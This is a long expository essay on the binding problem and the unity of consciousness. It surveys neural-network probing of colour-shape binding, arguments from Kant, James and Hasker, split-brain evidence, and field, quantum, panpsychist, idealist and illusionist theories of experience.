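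*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *H*(*O* | *F*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*, *F*),

where *H* is uncertainty measured in bits. In other words, this is how much *Z* reduces our uncertainty about the objects once we know the features. If our two scenes are the only possibilities and equally likely, one bit of uncertainty remains when we know that all four features are present. The four detectors do not reduce it at all.

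The researchers tested a vision network called DINOv2-Large on images that each contained 18 objects, drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The network divides an image into patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch and a summary list for the whole image. The researchers trained different kinds of programs, called probes, to determine from these numbers which objects were present.

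| What the probe used | Share of binding information beyond the features |
|---|---|
| Summary, adding up weighted numbers | 0.8% |
| Summary, also multiplying pairs of numbers | 37.9% |
| Summary, with a deep neural network | 42.4% |
| All the patches, focusing on the relevant ones | 94.1% |

Almost all the information about which colour went with which shape was therefore available from the patches, but the probes found less than half of it in the summary. The patches probably preserved it because a patch that mostly shows one object keeps that object's colour and shape together. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han likewise reported at the symposium that location was the most useful feature in their simulations for working out which of an object's other features go together.

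These results partly support Scholte and de Haan, since the patches contained the information even though nobody had added a special binding mechanism. But they also show that a system can represent the features of a scene well and still represent their combinations badly, so binding is a real task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure what information someone could extract, which may be more than the network uses. We also can't tell from these results which method the brain uses.

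### Binding and experience

If neuroscientists discovered exactly how the brain joins red to the square, they could explain why the person says the square is red, why she reaches for it when asked for the red shape, and why she makes mistakes when she sees it too briefly. Roelfsema suggests that the spread of extra activity may be the same process as the broadcasting in workspace theory. That would also help explain why we are conscious of whole objects and not separate features.

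In 1995 Chalmers made the same objection to Crick and Koch's theory as to Baars's. He argued that their theory could explain how the brain binds and stores information, but that they only assumed this information comes with experience. The objection applies equally to raised firing rates. Chalmers also suspected that the brain binds some information unconsciously, in which case binding would not be enough for experience. He did not think Crick and Koch were trying to solve the hard problem, and he quoted a 1992 interview in which Koch proposed leaving subjective feelings aside because they "may not have a scientific solution".

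A physicalist can answer that experiencing the red square is just having its features bound and broadcast in the right way. If so, research on binding could identify which brain process the experience is. But experiments alone cannot show whether an experience is a brain process or a further effect of one, as Smart accepted in the case of pain.

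## The argument from unified experience to a non-physical mind

Neuroscientists who discovered how the brain assigns red to the square would still have to explain why someone can see the square and hear music together. Tim Bayne's *The Phenomenal Field* (2010) gives the example of hearing a rumba on a café stereo while watching a bartender mix a mojito. There is something it is like to hear the rumba, something it is like to see the bartender, and something it is like to do both at once. Bayne calls this togetherness phenomenal unity.

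A person can hear a rumba while seeing a bartender without experiencing the two as parts of one object. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out that a sight and a sound can belong to one moment of experience without belonging to the same thing, so a mechanism that binds colours to shapes may not explain phenomenal unity. Since the seventeenth century, some philosophers have argued that no physical mechanism could explain this unity.

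### From Descartes to James

Descartes argued that the mind and the body must be different things because a body can be divided and a mind cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness*, this unified, indivisible mind seems to have been Leibniz's model for the simple substances that he thought make up everything.

Kant discussed a clearer version of the argument in 1781. Suppose a thinker had parts, and each part thought one word of a verse. None of them would think the whole verse, so it seems that whatever thinks the verse cannot have parts. Kant considered this the most powerful argument of its kind, but he rejected it. He replied that several things acting together might produce one thought, just as the motions of a body's parts make up the motion of the body. He also thought that the "I" in "I think" seems simple only because it contains no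 information about what is doing the thinking.

Kant's comparison with motion is of limited help because it is not clear how to add up thoughts the way we add up the motions of a body's parts to work out how the body moves. In 1890 William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. Nobody is thinking the whole sentence, however closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks about his word.

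Even if the men told one another their words, the group would not have a thought of its own. One man, or all twelve, could then think the whole sentence, but each would be thinking it by himself. James used the example against the theory that minds are made of tiny bits of feeling. He did not think it proved that there is a soul, because a whole thought might be a single state that accompanies the activity of the whole brain.

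### Hasker's argument

The American philosopher William Hasker developed the argument into a case against materialism in *The Emergent Self* (1999) and restated it in a 2010 chapter, "Persons and the Unity of Consciousness."

1. Someone who looks around a room experiences many things together, as a single subject.
2. If this subject were a system of parts, its experience would consist in the states of its parts and the relations between them.
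3. No states of parts or relations between them amount to one experience being had as a whole.
4. So the subject is not a system of parts.
5. The brain and the body are systems of parts.
6. So the subject is neither the brain nor the body, and must be, or include, a non-physical mind.

Hasker defends line 3 by asking what could be aware of the whole room. A single neuron cannot hold that much information. If the information is spread over many neurons, each has only a fragment, and we can ask again what is aware of them all. The last line also assumes that the subject is not a tiny physical thing without parts, such as an electron. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* states this assumption as a separate premise, and few people would dispute it.

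In *You are Simple*, Barnett (2010) reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that no pair of people could itself be conscious. If you and Barnett each pinch your own arm, each of you feels pain, but the pair itself feels nothing. He then imagines that scientists shrink the two of you to the size of Paul McCartney's brain hemispheres, replace the hemispheres with you, and train you to exchange the signals they exchanged. When someone pinches McCartney's arm, the two of you process the signals and make his mouth say "Stop that!" Barnett finds it just as absurd as before that the pair should feel pain.

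He gets the same result when he adds more people, replaces people with neurons, or considers the organised system instead of the collection. He concludes that pairs lack consciousness because they have parts, and that you, who are conscious, have none. He admits that this will probably not persuade a confident materialist. As with Block's nation, we may learn very little from our failure to see experience among the parts.

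### Whether experience is unified

Some philosophers, including Dennett, think we overestimate how unified experience is. Introspection is not a reliable way to check, because a person has to attend to both the music and the bartender to find out whether she is experiencing them together, and that attention may be what brings them together.

But line 1 does not require all of a person's experiences to be unified all the time. In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025), Percy and Gómez-Emilsson point out that if you have ever experienced two words at the same time, there is already something to explain. *Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* discusses Warren Shrader's objection that a person can believe one thing and believe another without believing the two combined, so perhaps she can also have two experiences without having them together. This is a good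 reason not to assume that all of a person's experiences must be unified, but it does not show that none of them are.

The most famous evidence against unity comes from split-brain patients. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. The patients usually behave normally in daily life, but experiments have revealed surprising divisions. In one kind of experiment, which Hasker describes, the words "key ring" appear briefly on a screen so that "key" reaches only the right hemisphere and "ring" only the left. The patient says he saw "ring", because the left hemisphere controls speech, and he has no idea what kind of ring. But if he is asked to point with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he points to a key.

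Sometimes the hemispheres seem to compete. An eleven-year-old patient, L.B., held a pipe in his left hand, where he could not see it, and then had to write its name with the same hand. He slowly wrote "PI". The hand, apparently now under the left hemisphere's control, then changed the "I" to an "E" and quickly finished the word "PENCIL". The right hemisphere then seemed to take over again, and the hand crossed out the last five letters and drew a pipe. Another patient, W.J., was arranging blocks badly with his right hand, and his left hand kept coming in to help until he eventually sat on it.

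Hasker thinks the natural interpretation is that both hemispheres are conscious and have separate experiences. *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* sets out an argument for this interpretation. The patient experiences both "key" and "ring" but cannot use the two words together, so, according to the argument, he does not experience them together.

Bayne and Chalmers reject the last step. They cite an experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. People could report about 3.3 letters from any row he asked for, but only about 4.5 of the twelve when he asked for all of them. They plausibly saw all the letters together but could not use them all. A split-brain patient might likewise have a single experience of "key" and "ring" that he cannot fully use.

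Hasker replies that Sperling's subjects had too little time and memory to report twelve letters, whereas two short words should not overload anyone. This is a good reply. If the patient does experience "key ring" as a whole, we need to know why this experience has no effect on what he says or does. Bayne and Chalmers could answer that he lacks the nerve fibres to carry the information, but then the joint experience has no effects, and we have little reason to believe in it.

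In 2017 Yair Pinto and his colleagues questioned the classic findings after testing two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. The patients could report that something had appeared on either side, and roughly where, whether they answered in words or with either hand. The traditional account predicted that they could name only things on their right, and respond with the left hand only to things on their left. However, they could not compare images on opposite sides. Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

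Other researchers, including Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of the classic experiments, suggested that one hemisphere might give the other hints, for example by moving the eyes. Information might also cross through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons do not cut. In either case, the patients' answers could be unified even if their experiences were not.

A small connection may be enough to prevent a split. In 2025 Tyler Santander and his colleagues reported that activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated in patients with a completely cut corpus callosum than in other people. But a patient who still had about a centimetre of it at the back had nearly normal coordination and none of the usual signs of a split. As with all these studies, we cannot infer directly from this one how many experiences there are.

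None of this refutes line 1, because even if a patient has two streams of experience, each stream contains several things experienced together. The split-brain cases are harder to reconcile with the conclusion, because it is unclear how cutting nerve fibres could divide a mind that has no parts. Hasker accepts that this is a serious problem for Descartes's kind of dualism. He proposes instead that the brain generates the mind, much as a magnet generates a magnetic field, and that damage to the brain can divide the mind.

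The comparison with a magnet creates new problems. A magnetic field has parts, since it can be stronger in one place than in another. Closer To Truth's *Hasker's Unified Experience, Conscious Self, Causal Mind Requires a Brain-Generated Nonphysical Substance* also reports Brandon Rickabaugh's objection that if a brain cannot have a unified experience because it consists of parts, it is equally unclear how it could produce a mind without parts.

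### Whether a whole can have what its parts lack

Line 2 follows Wilfrid Sellars's principle that every property of a system consists in the properties of its parts and the relations between them. Trenton Merricks and Timothy O'Connor deny that this is always true. They think that when parts are suitably organised, the whole can have new properties that depend on the parts but do not consist in the parts' properties and relations. If unified experience is a property of this kind, the brain can have it, and a soul is not needed to explain it.

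A physicalist may be unable to accept this reply. On O'Connor's view, organised matter behaves in ways that do not follow from the laws that govern matter elsewhere. The physical facts would then not determine the facts about experience. Hasker says that someone who accepts properties this strange might as well accept a new individual that has them. That doesn't follow, since a new property of a brain is a smaller addition to the world than a new thing without parts. But the reply defends only the claim that the brain is the subject of experience, which a property dualist can also accept.

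An easier reply for most physicalists is to reject line 3. Neurons may do together what none of them does alone, like the wheels of the adding machine. A functionalist can say that experiencing the rumba and the bartender together just means that the brain can use information about both at once to remember, speak and act. James's twelve men do not use their words together in this way.

Hasker answers that this would solve only the engineering problem of how the brain coordinates information. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also distinguish that problem from the problem of what unifies experience. They argue that information processing in general cannot be what unifies experience, because the brain processes information at many levels at once, from molecules to whole regions, and much of this processing is unconscious. They allow that some special type of processing might unify experience.

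Their argument applies to computers too. In a feedforward neural network, signals pass in one direction only, from input to output. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) cites Percy and Agarwal's 2026 paper, *The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks*, to support the view that such networks can combine information but that this does not explain phenomenal unity. Hoel hopes researchers can show that no feedforward network could meet even the minimal conditions for such unity. That would take a further argument, because if combining information does not explain unity in a network, it does not explain it in a brain either, yet brains have unified experiences. We would need to know what else brains do that feedforward networks cannot.

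Line 3 is therefore little more than the explanatory gap applied to complex experiences. A physicalist who thinks that the look of red is a state of many neurons already accepts that many neurons can have one experience. If she is wrong about that, she is also wrong about the look of red. But the argument also emphasizes a question that du Bois-Reymond raised only in passing. Even if matter can have experiences, why do a person's neurons have one large experience together instead of billions of small ones?

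### Where one experience stops

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, add that a theory of how experiences join must also explain why they stop joining. They credit this problem to the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg, though the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had already asked in 1951 why consciousness belongs to his whole body and not to his cells or the state he lived in.

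If two things were experienced together whenever they affected each other, a single experience would include a person's neurons, their muscles, and the brains of people who hear them speak. We could try to draw the boundary where the connections become weak, but any threshold seems arbitrary. Some connections inside a brain are also weak, so this boundary would divide one person into several subjects.

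Under integrated information theory, each set of units has a value for how much it influences itself as a whole, and when several sets overlap, only the one with the highest value is conscious. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson interpret this to mean that the conscious set exists as a single thing, and that its parts do not exist in their own right while it lasts. A larger set that included someone else's brain would normally have a lower value, so the two people would not merge into one consciousness.

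The rule provides both unity and a boundary, but it is very hard to test. Checking that the boundary falls in the right place requires values that nobody can calculate for a whole human brain. The theory's predictions about the brain also did poorly in the Cogitate study.

A further difficulty arises when the brain's activity changes. A separate region might grow until it has a higher value than the set that was conscious a moment ago. If the person stays where she was, a second subject has appeared in her brain, and hers is no longer the largest consciousness there. If she moves to the new region, she does so without passing through the tissue in between. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that the theory's supporters could deny that a self lasts from one moment to the next. This would avoid the dilemma, and some philosophers believe it for other reasons. But it would not explain why having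 the highest value should make many units into one subject. The theory treats that as a basic principle.

### The brain's electromagnetic field

The biologist Johnjoe McFadden has argued since the early 2000s that consciousness is located in the brain's electromagnetic field. Every neuron that fires changes this field, so the field contains information from many neurons in a physically continuous form. Hunt (2026), in *The goo that binds us*, defends a similar theory and says that fields are naturally unified, which would mean the brain needs no special mechanism to bring experiences together.

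The best evidence is that the field can affect neurons. Hunt cites experiments in which electric fields as weak as 0.74 millivolts per millimetre, within the brain's normal range, altered the timing of neurons' firing. This answers the objection that the field is merely a by-product of firing. The experiments do not show that the field is conscious, since many things in the brain affect when neurons fire, including the chemicals that pass between them.

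Hunt also argues that fields are fast enough to connect distant parts of the brain. He says they travel at about 50 kilometres a second, compared with 10 to 100 metres a second for nerve impulses. He calls this a 5,000-fold advantage, but that is true only for the slowest of these impulses. In any case, speed does not explain how separate parts form a single experience, since James's twelve men would still have twelve separate minds even if they could shout their words to one another instantly.

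A continuous field is also probably not unified in the relevant sense. The field has a strength and direction at each point, and its value at one point does not include its value at another. A lake is continuous too, and we can still describe it region by region. Hasker could therefore ask again which part of the field is aware of the whole. Electromagnetic fields also extend beyond the skull and overlap with other fields, so the theory needs a boundary for the conscious field.

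Hunt has proposed in earlier work that a conscious being extends as far as its parts share a rhythm, with the slowest shared rhythm setting the limit. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for a sharper boundary in the topology of the field, meaning the features of its shape that survive stretching and bending. They suggest that parts of the field could form closed pockets, each of which would be one subject. Whether a pocket is closed would not depend on an arbitrary threshold or on the observer. They also think a pocket could act on the brain as a whole.

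This proposal is an ingenious answer to where an experience stops, but it has yet to be tested. The paper describes the simulations and experiments that would be needed. Even if brains contain such pockets, we would still need a reason to believe that everything inside one is experienced together.

### Quantum wholes

Quantum physics offers a more direct answer to line 2. Two particles can be entangled, so that the pair has a definite state even though neither particle does. Someone who knew everything about each particle separately would not know the state of the pair. The pair is therefore a physical whole that is more than its parts considered one by one, and physicists accept entanglement for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

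Wang (2024), in *An Anti-physicalist Argument From the Unity of Consciousness*, considers this answer. Wang argues that experiences cannot exist outside the unified whole to which they belong, whereas a chair leg can exist without the chair, and that no collection of particles is like an experience in this respect. Wang admits that small quantum systems may be exceptions but says that people are too large to count as one. Size alone does not rule people out. Quantum physics still applies to large objects, for which Newton's laws are a good approximation, and a superconductor shows quantum behaviour on a large scale. Experiments are needed to determine whether a living brain does too.

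In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) defends a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, on which consciousness depends on a collective quantum state of the microtubules in many neurons. Microtubules are thin protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and transport materials. A single quantum state spread across the cortex would be one physical thing, so it could correspond to one experience.

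Some of the evidence comes from anaesthetics, which bind to microtubules. When Wiest's laboratory gave rats another drug that binds to microtubules, the rats took significantly longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This suggests that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but does not show that they do so through quantum effects. Wiest argues, however, that their known effects on signalling between neurons do not explain the result.

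More direct evidence comes from an unusual kind of MRI scan, with which one team detected a signal in people's brains that it interpreted as a sign of entanglement. The signal differed between sleep and waking and was related to short-term memory. Another researcher disputed the interpretation. Wiest objects that this critic offered no other explanation of the signal, but an unexplained signal is weak evidence for something as surprising as entanglement throughout a brain.

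The main objection is that the brain is too warm and wet to sustain the quantum states the theory requires. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that collisions with surrounding molecules would destroy them in well under a trillionth of a second. Defenders of the theory reply that he assumed unrealistic distances within the proteins and ignored the energy that living cells constantly supply. Experiments have since found some quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature. These results make the theory less implausible, but they fall far short of showing a single quantum state that spans the cortex and lasts long enough to matter.

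Pearce, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, accepts that such states break down almost at once. He suggests that our experience is a rapid succession of them, each lasting less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). In each state, the neurons that process colour, shape and movement would form one quantum whole. He proposes to look for the interference these states should produce in laboratory-grown networks of neurons, and says a negative result would refute his theory.

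Pearce deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because ordinary quantum theory already allows such brief states, and finding them would not show that they are experiences. Timing is another problem, because neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, at least a trillion times longer than one of Pearce's states. He has to explain how something so brief could contain the colour and shape that the brain took many thousandths of a second to work out.

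Wiest and Pearce both treat matter as already related to experience. Wiest assumes that it has basic properties from which experience can arise, and Pearce believes that it consists entirely of experience.

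## Since 2006: views that make consciousness basic

If the arguments against physicalism succeed, a complete physical description of the world leaves experience out. Chalmers concludes that we should treat experience, or something that gives rise to it, as basic, like mass, charge and spacetime, which physicists do not explain by anything deeper. As DeBrota and List (2026) explain in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, he compares this to how James Clerk Maxwell and others in the nineteenth century added electromagnetic fields to the properties that Newton's mechanics recognised. However, electromagnetic fields move things, and it is much harder to say what effects basic experiences would have.

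### Laws linking brains to experiences

In Newton's physics, every body with mass has a gravitational field, and nothing deeper explains why. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, suggest that a law linking physical states to experiences could have the same form. For example, it might be a law that a system has an experience whenever its integrated information, a measure of how much it influences itself as a whole, is above a certain level. A further law might give experiences effects on physical things. The first law alone gives the epiphenomenalism that Huxley defended, and adding the second gives interactionism.

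Critics often object that such laws are brute, meaning that nothing explains them. Whittenberger (2026), in *Brain-Dependent Dualism*, accepts this. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had asked how brain activity can trigger feelings, and Whittenberger answers, "It just does! It is a brute fact." Chalmers points out that nothing explains the basic laws of physics either. One could give the same reply to Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia, who asked Descartes how a mind and a body could affect each other if they are different substances.

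This is a good answer to the complaint that the laws are basic, but it helps less with their content. Whittenberger takes it as a brute fact that enough neurons, wired in a certain way, give rise to consciousness. Smart could not believe in a law of that kind. A law about integrated information would look more like physics, because it would apply a single mathematical quantity to everything. But some law would also have to specify what each experience is like, and nobody has found a simple one that distinguishes the look of red from the smell of ammonia.

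### The exclusion argument

Laws that run in both directions conflict with causal closure, the claim that physical effects have only physical causes. The simplest argument from closure is that consciousness has physical effects and must therefore be physical. A dualist can reply that assuming closure begs the question. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a more careful argument, which Mørch's *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023) sets out roughly as follows.

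1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Conscious states cause physical events, as when pain makes someone move her arm.
3. These events do not have two sufficient causes.
4. So conscious states are physical.

If signals in a woman's nerves are enough to move her arm, a separate pain has no part in causing the movement. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument because the physical cause excludes any other. It is also a problem for functionalists who distinguish pain from the brain state that fills its role, since the brain state alone seems to cause the movement.

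Epiphenomenalists reject the second premise. Mørch quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if his itching does not cause his scratching, "it's the end of the world". Fodor's remark shows how much we would dislike epiphenomenalism, but it does not show that the view is false.

A few dualists reject the third premise and hold that a pain and the nerve signals that accompany it can each be enough to cause the same movement. Two causes can work this way, as when two bullets hit a man's head and heart at the same moment and either would have killed him. But the pain and the nerve signals would have to work this way every time, and the pain would never cause a movement that the signals would not have caused anyway. Mørch finds it extremely implausible that laws about experience would happen to match the laws about neurons so exactly.

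Interactionists reject the first premise, causal closure, so their position depends on how strong the evidence for it is. People often cite the conservation of energy, but a non-physical mind might only pass on energy it had received from the body. Physiology provides better evidence, because researchers have studied the body in detail and found no sign of a non-physical force. This does not prove closure, since they have not traced every event in a brain, but interactionists still need to say where the mind could be acting.

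One suggestion is that complex systems obey special laws that do not follow from the physics of their parts, as Broad thought possible. There is no clear evidence of such laws, and most people who believe in them think they also apply to molecules or cells. An interactionist would have to explain why a mind is responsible for the new behaviour in brains but not in bacteria.

### Consciousness and quantum collapse

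Most interactionists who appeal to physics draw on quantum mechanics. It describes a particle by a wave function, which can be a superposition of several positions, so that the particle has no single position. The wave function normally changes smoothly, following the Schrödinger equation. When someone measures the particle's position, the wave function collapses and the particle is found in one place. Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result, but its textbook form does not define what counts as a measurement.

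In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory. If the friend obeys the same equation as everything else, he should enter a superposition of seeing different results. Wigner thought this was absurd and suggested that consciousness collapses the superposition.

Chalmers and McQueen point out that philosophers reject interactionism because it seems to conflict with physics, while many physicists reject Wigner's proposal because it seems to require dualism. Neither reason counts against someone who accepts both views. But physics doesn't require these views, because in other interpretations of quantum mechanics, wave functions collapse without observers or never collapse.

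Chalmers and McQueen think the quantum Zeno effect refutes the simplest version of the proposal, in which experiences can never be in superposition. Measuring a system very frequently can stop it from changing, so if consciousness were constantly collapsing its own state, it would be stuck in that state. They therefore suggest that superpositions of experiences can form but soon collapse, and do so faster the more the experiences differ. They use integrated information theory to determine which systems have experiences and how different those experiences are.

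A large quantum computer has to keep its parts in superposition while it works. Chalmers and McQueen's model predicts that a computer with the wrong kind of internal organisation would lose its superpositions, however well engineers protected it from ordinary disturbances.

McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023) worked out the smallest test case in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*. It is a circuit of two elements that swap their values, 0 or 1, at every step, and the researchers suggest building it from two photons in a loop of optical cable. Integrated information theory implies that even this system is very slightly conscious. On the version of the theory that Chalmers and McQueen used, the circuit's four possible states are four different experiences, so a superposition of two states would also be a superposition of two experiences. On the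 newest version, all four states are the same experience, so the circuit would not work as a test.

McQueen and colleagues also proved that the laws of collapse would have to be complicated. In the simplest kind of model, a single quantity assigns each experience a point on a line, and the distance between two points determines how quickly a superposition of those experiences collapses. But three experiences that all differ equally cannot be equally far apart on a line, so the model needs more quantities, and soon a great many. In the newest version of integrated information theory, one example with only five elements has more than 13,000 relations that the laws would have to take into account. This makes the proposal much less attractive, because supporters had hoped to test it easily on small systems.

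Even a successful test would not establish dualism, because a physicalist could say that consciousness is integrated information and that integrated information causes collapse. But it would weaken the case for causal closure by showing that consciousness might have a role in physics.

*The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review of the physics, describes the idea that consciousness causes collapse as discredited. It repeats the physicist John Bell's joke asking whether the universe had to wait for the first living cell before its wave function could collapse. The joke is less effective against Chalmers and McQueen's model, in which something as simple as a pair of photons might be conscious.

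A more serious objection is that the proposal does not preserve the belief that people pull their hands away because it hurts. Quantum mechanics fixes the probability of each outcome. If pain made it more likely that a hand would pull away, the outcomes in brains should depart from those probabilities, and nobody has found that they do. If pain only triggers the collapse, the outcome is random, whereas James had hoped that consciousness could make some outcomes more likely than others. Chalmers has suggested that even a random role might be enough, but it is hard to see how it could preserve that belief.

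### What matter is in itself

Russellian monists try to give experience a role without changing physics. They start from Bertrand Russell's 1927 point that physicists tell us what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves. Russellian monists argue that something must do the attracting and repelling, just as a computer program needs hardware to run. Our own experience is the one thing we know by more than its effects. Perhaps all matter is, in itself, experience or something simpler that can make up experiences.

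Panpsychists take experience itself to be basic, while panprotopsychists take the simpler ingredients of experience to be basic. Neither has to believe that tables and rocks are conscious, since the particles in a rock could each have very simple experiences without the rock as a whole having any.

Suppose a woman touches a hot pan. A Russellian monist agrees that her nerves fire, her muscles contract, and physical laws cover every step, but thinks that her pain belongs to the inner nature of her brain activity. The pain doesn't compete with that activity to move her hand, just as a computer's hardware doesn't compete with its software. In Mørch's terms, closure is true if it means that physical laws cover all the causal relations we need, which is the most the evidence supports. It is false if it means that causes have only the properties physicists describe, because nothing could have those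 properties alone.

The view that consciousness is the inner nature of matter is the most elegant reply to the exclusion argument, but some philosophers deny that matter needs an inner nature. They think an electron is nothing more than its powers to affect other things. Mørch answers that a world of pure structure would be no different from a mathematical object. Her opponents reply that the physical world differs because it contains causes and effects.

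It is also unclear whether what the inner nature is like affects what happens. If something painless had occupied the same place in the structure, the hand would apparently have moved anyway. Mørch thinks that pain makes creatures avoid things because of how it feels, so nothing painless could have had the same effects. That is plausible for pain, but it is hard to say what the claim would mean for whatever makes electrons repel each other.

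In 2006 the British philosopher Galen Strawson argued for panpsychism in another way.

1. Our experiences arise from the matter in our brains.
2. If that matter were completely without experience, nothing about it could explain why they arise, and even God could not understand it.
3. Nothing arises in such an unintelligible way.
4. So the matter in our brains involves experience from the start.

Since the atoms in a brain are the same as atoms elsewhere, it would be strange if only those in brains involved experience. The argument did much to revive interest in panpsychism. People who accept basic linking laws will reject the third line, because they already believe that experience arises from matter for no deeper reason. Nagel had considered a similar argument in 1979 and could not find the mistake in it, but he thought the conclusion too implausible to accept.

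### The combination problem

Du Bois-Reymond warned in 1872 that even if every atom were conscious, that would not explain why a person has a single consciousness. Philosophers now call this the combination problem, and Chalmers considers it easily the most serious difficulty for Russellian monism. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, Gambini (2025) follows Chalmers in dividing the problem into problems about subjects, qualities and structure.

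The problem about subjects is how a large number of tiny subjects could make up one person, given that James's twelve men do not make up one thinker. The problem about qualities is how the experiences of particles could add up to the look of red, the smell of ammonia and everything else that people experience. Physicists recognise only about 17 kinds of fundamental particle, so there may be few basic qualities to combine. The problem about structure is that experiences do not seem to be arranged like brains. A clear sky looks smooth and continuous, but the brain of the person looking at it consists of separate particles arranged quite differently.

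Panpsychists can say that a person's experience is nothing more than the experiences of her particles, related in the right way. But Philip Goff pointed out in 2009 that we seem able to conceive of all those particles' experiences existing without the person's. If conceiving of zombies is a good reason to reject physicalism, this should be a good reason to reject panpsychism.

Panpsychists can say instead that the small experiences cause a new, large one. But the inner natures of the particles already underlie everything the brain does, so the new experience has nothing left to cause. Someone who gave up physicalism because of the explanatory gap, and dualism because of causal closure, therefore faces one of those problems again. She also has to answer Hasker's question about how a system of many parts can have one experience, and giving each part its own experience does not seem to help.

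Goff later suggested that relations have an inner nature too. Some relation between particles that physicists describe from the outside might, in itself, be the relation of being experienced together. If so, anyone who knew the natures of the particles and of the relation could deduce the larger experience. It is hard to say which relation this is. Goff thought it would have to be a basic one, such as distance. But everything in space is at some distance from everything else, so any two things would share a single experience, including a woman and her cat, or half a rock and the air around it.

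Mørch and William Seager propose that small experiences fuse, as drops of water do when they run together. The small experiences stop existing, and the large one takes over their causal role in the brain. However, the particles in a brain do not seem to disappear into a larger whole. Mørch suggests that integrated information might mark where fusion happens, because integrated information theory holds that, among overlapping systems, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious.

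Gambini thinks that particles fuse into a single subject when they become entangled. An entangled pair is more than its parts considered separately, so entanglement fits the idea of fusion better than anything in classical physics does, and it might explain how many subjects become one. It is less clear how entanglement would produce the look of red. Gambini admits that his view needs evidence that robust entanglement occurs in the brain and is connected to the firing of neurons. He also wants experience to influence which neurons fire, and this brings back the interactionist's difficulty with quantum probabilities.

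Panprotopsychists can correctly say that we do not know what the simpler ingredients are, so we cannot rule out that they combine into experiences. But a physicalist could say much the same about undiscovered facts of physics.

In a 2017 book, Goff also argued that the whole universe is conscious and that our minds are parts or aspects of its mind. He thinks it is easier to understand how a large mind could contain smaller ones than how small minds could combine into a large one. But it is puzzling how one person's ignorance or pain could be part of a mind that also contains everyone else's experiences, and the universe does not appear to have the organisation that minds need.

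### Idealism and first-personal facts

Idealists hold that reality is fundamentally mental. For the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, a tree is only a collection of perceptions, so there is no independent matter for experience to arise from. But it is hard to explain why the tree is still there when you close your eyes and open them again. Berkeley said that God produces our perceptions in a regular order. An idealist could appeal to basic laws about perceptions instead, but these would have to be far more complicated than the laws of physics.

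Bernardo Kastrup, a contemporary idealist, believes in a single universal consciousness. On his view, the physical world is how this consciousness appears from the outside, and each person is like a whirlpool in it. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, defend a related view on which only living bodies are signs of a conscious subject, and they conclude that an AI that begged not to be switched off would not be conscious. They say that idealism avoids the hard problem, but they list an unsolved problem for each kind of idealism they discuss. Kastrup has to explain how one consciousness divides into many, which is the combination problem in reverse, and Bekkers and Ciaunica have to explain how separate living individuals form.

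DeBrota and List explore the possibility that reality contains irreducibly first-personal facts. If List is looking at a beige screen, it is true for everyone that List is seeing beige, but "I am seeing beige" is true only from his perspective. They point out that dualists and panpsychists, like physicalists, describe the world as an outside observer would. If there are irreducibly first-personal facts, such a description would be incomplete, whatever properties were added to it.

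DeBrota and List argue that if we accept first-personal facts, we have to give up at least one of three assumptions: that there is only one world, that all the facts in it fit together, and that they hold absolutely rather than relative to someone. Most philosophers would say instead that when List says "I am seeing beige", he is expressing an ordinary fact about himself, much as "it is raining now", said at noon, expresses a fact about noon. Even if there are first-personal facts, we still need to know why they come with working brains and apparently not with rocks, so we may need linking laws after all.

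## Since 2016: the view that qualia are an illusion

Dualists and panpsychists add something to the physicist's picture of the world to account for qualia. A physicalist can instead deny that qualia exist. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) argued for this with a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep a brand of coffee tasting the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started, but six years later neither likes it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him, but he has become harder to please. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but his sense of taste has changed, so the coffee now tastes different to him.

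Dennett asked how they could know this. Perhaps the taste has changed for Chase so gradually that he never noticed, and his standards have stayed the same. Perhaps both have shifted a little. He can only compare today's taste with his memory of an old one, and the memory may have changed too. Other people could test him. If he failed to recognise a coffee he had sipped a few minutes earlier, his memory of a taste from six years ago would be hard to trust. But then the testers would know more than Chase about how his experiences had changed.

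This is a problem for qualia in the loaded sense. If people know their qualia without any chance of error, Chase should be able to tell whether the taste or his standards changed. And if the taste is a property of the experience itself, apart from how he reacts to it, there should be a definite answer even if no test could find it. Alter, Howell and Kind, in *Coffee Tasters*, say the case casts doubt on whether the traditional idea of qualia is coherent. Dennett went further and concluded that there are no qualia.

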